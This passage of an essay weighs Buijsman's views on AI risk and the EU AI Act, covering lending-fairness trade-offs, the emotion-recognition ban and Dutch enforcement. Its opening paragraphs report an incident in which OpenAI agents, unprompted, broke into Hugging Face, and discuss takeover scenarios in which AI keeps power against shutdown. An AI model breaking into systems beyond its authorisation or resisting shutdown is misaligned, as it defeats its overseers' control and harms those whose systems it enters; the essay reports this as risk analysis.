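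Nobody asked the agents to do this, and the incident involved neither a user trusting a wrong answer nor a state turning a useful tool against its citizens. Buijsman's claim covers it only if "how we use it" includes how a company trains its models and how well it contains them. OpenAI was responsible for both, so this wider reading is possible. But if every human decision about AI counts as use, no accident could prove him wrong, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide which danger to work on first.

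The break-in is still far from a takeover. Christiano's side has to show that such aims persist outside tests, and that AI systems could keep power while people tried to shut them down. It also has to justify the three years, because developers can improve their training and monitoring in that time.

Several Dutch critics think the larger mistake is to overrate AI. In 2023 Marleen Stikker, director of the Amsterdam research institute Waag, called the worry that AI might take on a life of its own "nonsense", according to HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen*. Michael Biehl, professor of machine learning in Groningen, told Vlek, in *The GenAI-bubble will burst, but don't give up on AI altogether*, that factual errors are intrinsic to generative AI and will not disappear with the next version.

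The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *Denken is meer dan we denken* that people underrate human thinking and overrate AI, and that "automated plagiarism" is a better name for systems like ChatGPT. She says she and her colleagues have proved mathematically that AI with human-like general intelligence is not about to arrive. Her argument relies on problems that would take any computer an astronomical number of steps. One example she gives is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 30 cities there are more possible routes than seconds since the Big Bang, and she says no method is guaranteed to work without checking them all.

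That is wrong. A method from 1962 finds the shortest trip between *n* cities in roughly *n*² × 2^*n* steps. For 30 cities that is about a trillion steps, which a modern computer can manage. The number of steps still grows exponentially with *n*, so her general point about hard problems holds. But a problem that is too hard to solve in general can be manageable at the size somebody needs, and an approximate answer is often good enough. "Automated plagiarism" is also a poor description of systems that have proved theorems nobody had proved before.

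To answer Christiano, these critics would have to show that AI will remain too weak to do serious harm on its own. Showing that it can't think like a person isn't enough, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to. The rise in the Remote Labor Index makes it hard to argue that AI will stay that weak.

Van Rooij's warning does support Buijsman on everyday decisions. An official who overrates a fraud-detection system is less likely to question it, and the software in the childcare benefits scandal was far simpler than ChatGPT. Buijsman was right that this harm deserves attention whether or not AI ever takes over. That doesn't make the fear of a takeover a distraction, since giving people a proper way to object to a benefits decision would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

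## What Buijsman wants from AI regulation

In the 2023 Delta interview, Buijsman supported bringing ChatGPT under the AI Act. But he thought the European Parliament was asking for too many good things at once, and that society would have to choose between them openly. He also advised legislators, "don't forget the enforcement". The government wanted the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) to monitor the country's algorithms, but he said the authority already had too few people to supervise privacy.

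### The AI Act and ChatGPT

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as manipulating people or collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet. It allows high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, but sets strict requirements for data, risk management and human oversight. Most other uses face few requirements or none, although chatbot providers must make clear that users are talking to a machine.

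This scheme works well for a system with one purpose, but as Buijsman pointed out, people can use ChatGPT to write code or exams. If the law covered only uses, an employer that ranked CVs with ChatGPT would be responsible for a model it could neither inspect nor change. That is a better reason to regulate the models themselves than Buijsman's worry about fake news.

The final Act of June 2024 does regulate them, as "general-purpose AI models". Developers must document how a model works, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "high-impact capabilities" must also identify and reduce "systemic risks", for instance to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In an answer to parliamentary questions,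 the Dutch government said that far-reaching autonomy might create a systemic risk (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The rules are therefore at least as relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face as to fake news.

The Act takes effect in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The Flemish Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *brAInfood* gives the new dates.

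| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can fine those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits |
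| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

### Why fairness can cost a bank money

Parliament wanted AI systems to be secure, transparent, traceable, non-discriminatory, environmentally friendly and under human supervision. Buijsman called this a wish list that nobody could fulfil perfectly. For example, he said that in simulations, lending "completely fairly" costs a bank 30 to 40% of its profit, because the bank then gives more loans to people who can't repay them and end up in debt.

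The cost of fairness depends on what the bank has to make equal. Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply for loans. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 50 would. A repaid loan earns the bank €100, a default costs it €200, and the bank can predict perfectly who will repay.

| Policy | Loans in A and B | Defaults | Good borrowers refused | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay | 80 and 50 | 0 | 0 | €13,000 |
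| Approve 65 in each group | 65 and 65 | 15 | 15 | €8,500 |
| Approve 50 in each group | 50 and 50 | 0 | 30 | €10,000 |

One definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups. The bank can achieve this by approving 65 people in each, which keeps the total at 130 loans. It then refuses 15 good borrowers in group A and lends to 15 people in group B who default, and its profit falls by 35%. If it approves 50 in each group instead, profit falls by 23% and nobody defaults, but 30 good borrowers in group A go without a loan.

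Another definition of fairness, equal opportunity, requires the bank to approve the same share of *good borrowers* in each group. The first policy already does this because it approves all of them, so the bank loses nothing by being fair in this sense.

Buijsman's explanation of the cost, that the bank lends to people who can't repay, therefore applies only to the policy of 65 loans per group. The example also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of harm. Both policies with equal approval rates make 30 wrong decisions out of 200, but only the policy of 65 loans per group leaves people in debt. The size of the losses also matters, as *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) stresses. If a default cost the bank only €50, approving 65 people in each group would earn it €10,750, more than approving 50 in each.

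Banks can't predict perfectly who will repay, so equal opportunity usually reduces their profit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, calculated the loss from 301,536 American credit scores. A lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires the lender to approve the same share of future defaulters in every group. It reduces profit more because the scores predict best for white applicants and the rule doesn't let the lender benefit from the difference.

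Buijsman's figure is close to the 30% loss under demographic parity, but he named no source in the interview, and the figure more likely came from another study. His July 2023 paper, *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, cites *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) on how fairness affects a bank's profits, but doesn't cite the paper by Hardt and colleagues.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight methods for making lending fairer on seven sets of real loan data, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. Completely removing the gap in error rates between the age groups cost more than 35% of profit. The method that scored best on fairness cost about 31%. But bringing the gap below 20 percentage points cost only about 5%. They call the remaining discrimination reasonable, though a gap of 19 points would still be large. If this was Buijsman's source, he gave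 the cost of perfect fairness but left out that the first improvements cost much less.

All these figures depend on the data being right about who would repay. A bank sees repayments only from people it has lent to. If it used to charge group B higher interest, that may have caused some of them to default. Suppose 60 people in group B, rather than 50, would repay on normal terms. A bank that trusts its records then refuses ten good borrowers and loses €1,000 in profit. Correcting the records would make its lending fairer, more accurate and more profitable.

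Buijsman told Delta that an algorithm becomes less accurate when it discriminates less, because it matches an unfair reality less closely. That holds only if the records describe reality accurately, and Hardt and colleagues warn that they may not. They also prove that two very different systems can produce identical statistics. One relies on a trait such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which doesn't help predict repayment once ethnicity is known, while the other relies on income. To tell them apart, someone has to find out where the data came from.

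### Who should choose

Buijsman wants society to make "conscious trade-offs" about which company choices it finds acceptable. In his paper, he proposes a rule for making them, based on the American philosopher John Rawls's view that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Under this rule, a bank should choose the policy that most improves the finances of the worst-off group, counting both the loans that help people and the debts that ruin them.

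He applies the rule to a study of American mortgages in which a method for reducing bias raised the number of loans to black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. The rate of false positives, which he takes to be loans people can't afford, rose by 362%. He thinks black applicants may have ended up worse off. He also accepts a limit on what fairness may cost the bank, because a bankrupt bank can't help anyone. He is more willing to require equal selection rates for jobs and education, because both give people access to positions in society.

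*Measuring the right thing* (2025) objects that Buijsman appeals to the influence of Rawls's theory without ever defending it. The objection is fair. Someone who thinks a bank should maximise the total benefit to its customers would choose differently, and Buijsman admits that other theories lead to other trade-offs. His rule clarifies what people disagree about, but a public decision still has to settle the disagreement.

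The decision may also differ from one use to another. In the chapter *Ethics of AI*, Buijsman and his Delft colleagues Klenk and van den Hoven point out that people have a right to social benefits if they need them, but not to a bank loan. A government therefore has less excuse than a bank for tolerating bias.

Making such choices well requires data. In his Delta portrait, Buijsman says the government often protects people's privacy by not recording sensitive information such as a second nationality, so it can't check whether its systems treat people who have one differently. The 2026 amendment helps a little by allowing providers and users of any AI system to process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and reduce bias, if they have no other way and take suitable precautions. Nationality isn't in this category, though, so ordinary privacy law still governs his example.

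The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but it doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use. From December 2027, some organisations, including public bodies and banks that score borrowers, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use such a system. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP urged them in August 2026 to start preparing. The assessment may force a bank to write down its choice of measure and defend it to a supervisor, but Buijsman asked for society to make that choice openly.

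### The burden on companies

Lundbæk (2023) wrote in *The AI Act must also consider implementation* that the Act was "a matter of existence" for many young technology companies. He runs the AI company Xayn, so he has an interest in lighter rules, but the economic argument is serious. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with ten employees may have to write nearly the same risk assessment as one with ten thousand, with far fewer sales to pay for it. Strict rules can therefore give an advantage to the large companies they were meant to restrain.

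Michael Veale, who studies digital regulation at University College London, made a related criticism at a panel described in the University of Groningen's *AI Act makes Europe forerunner yet there are plenty of concerns too*. He said the Act mainly targets small and medium-sized companies that use Big Tech's AI and leaves out the big platforms. The Act's duties for general-purpose models partly address this criticism, because they fall on developers such as OpenAI and Google.

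In questions to the government, the liberal-conservative VVD argues that AI development needs to move quickly because Europe is already far behind China and the United States (Tweede Kamer, *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2026). The Dutch draft law at least adds no national requirements to the European ones, according to Conventus Law.

The critics won a good deal in 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, extended several concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, and relaxed the duty to train staff in AI. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also leaves the people assessed by these systems with less protection in the meantime. An applicant rejected by recruitment software in 2026 can still rely on privacy and equal-treatment law, but has to wait until December 2027 for the Act's high-risk protections. Buijsman was talking about this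 kind of trade-off between companies' costs and applicants' protection.

### Emotion recognition in job interviews

Buijsman told Delta that the rules allowed employers to use AI to assess candidates' emotions in job interviews, provided they met many requirements. That matched the Commission's original 2021 proposal. The text that Parliament's committees approved in May 2023 already banned emotion recognition in the workplace, though it didn't specify whether the ban covered job applicants.

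The final Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include recruitment in this ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision, but their interpretation makes sense. The ban exists partly because employers have power over workers, and an applicant who needs the job is hardly in a stronger position than an employee. The practice Buijsman described as allowed under conditions is therefore almost certainly illegal now.

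However, the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that guesses a candidate's mood from a written transcript is not banned, and counts as high-risk only because it helps to select applicants. Buijsman and colleagues also think that first-round interviews by AI make recruitment harder to understand and reduce applicants' control over it. The ban does not address this wider problem, because a system can have these effects without analysing anyone's emotions.

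### Who enforces the Act in the Netherlands

A ban helps an applicant only if somebody enforces it. The government wants ten supervisors, according to its letter of 20 April 2026, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). The AP would supervise nearly all the banned practices, the transparency rules and most high-risk uses, including recruitment. The RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, would be the central contact point and coordinate the work together with the AP.

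Buijsman had feared that the AP would have to monitor every algorithm in the country, but the plan gives it a smaller role. The financial markets authority, the AFM, and the central bank, DNB, would supervise the bank in the lending example. The AFM says in its *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026) that the proposed split of powers between the two hinders effective supervision. The European Commission is responsible for supervising the models behind ChatGPT. The left-wing party PRO asked the government whether this leaves supervision open to political pressure from the United States.

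The Dutch supervisors get their formal powers under the Act only when a national law takes effect, and the government accepted in April that this law would be late. The bans have already applied since February 2025, because the Act binds companies directly. In the meantime, the AP can use privacy law against an employer who analyses applicants' faces, but it can't enforce the AI Act's own ban.

The AP's finances support Buijsman's warning. Its budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and will fall to €49.4 million by 2030, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). That is about 18% less than in 2026, and the AP says it needs €100 million. It already struggles to deal with privacy complaints on time, and complaints rose by 75% in 2025, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AP ontvangt fors meer privacyklachten*. The government may still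 add money for the new work, but its letter also mentions moving money from existing tasks as an option. The Christian Democratic party CDA asked how the government would ensure that the AP could cope.

Buijsman was too gloomy when he said that supervision of privacy law "never got off to a good start". In 2024 the AP fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without enough protection, which shows that a small authority can take on a very large company. But Uber said it would contest the fine, and Buijsman had warned that big technology companies can pay for endless lawsuits. Each case ties up lawyers whom the AP also needs for complaints about a landlord or an employer, and from December 2027 it will need them for high-risk AI as well.
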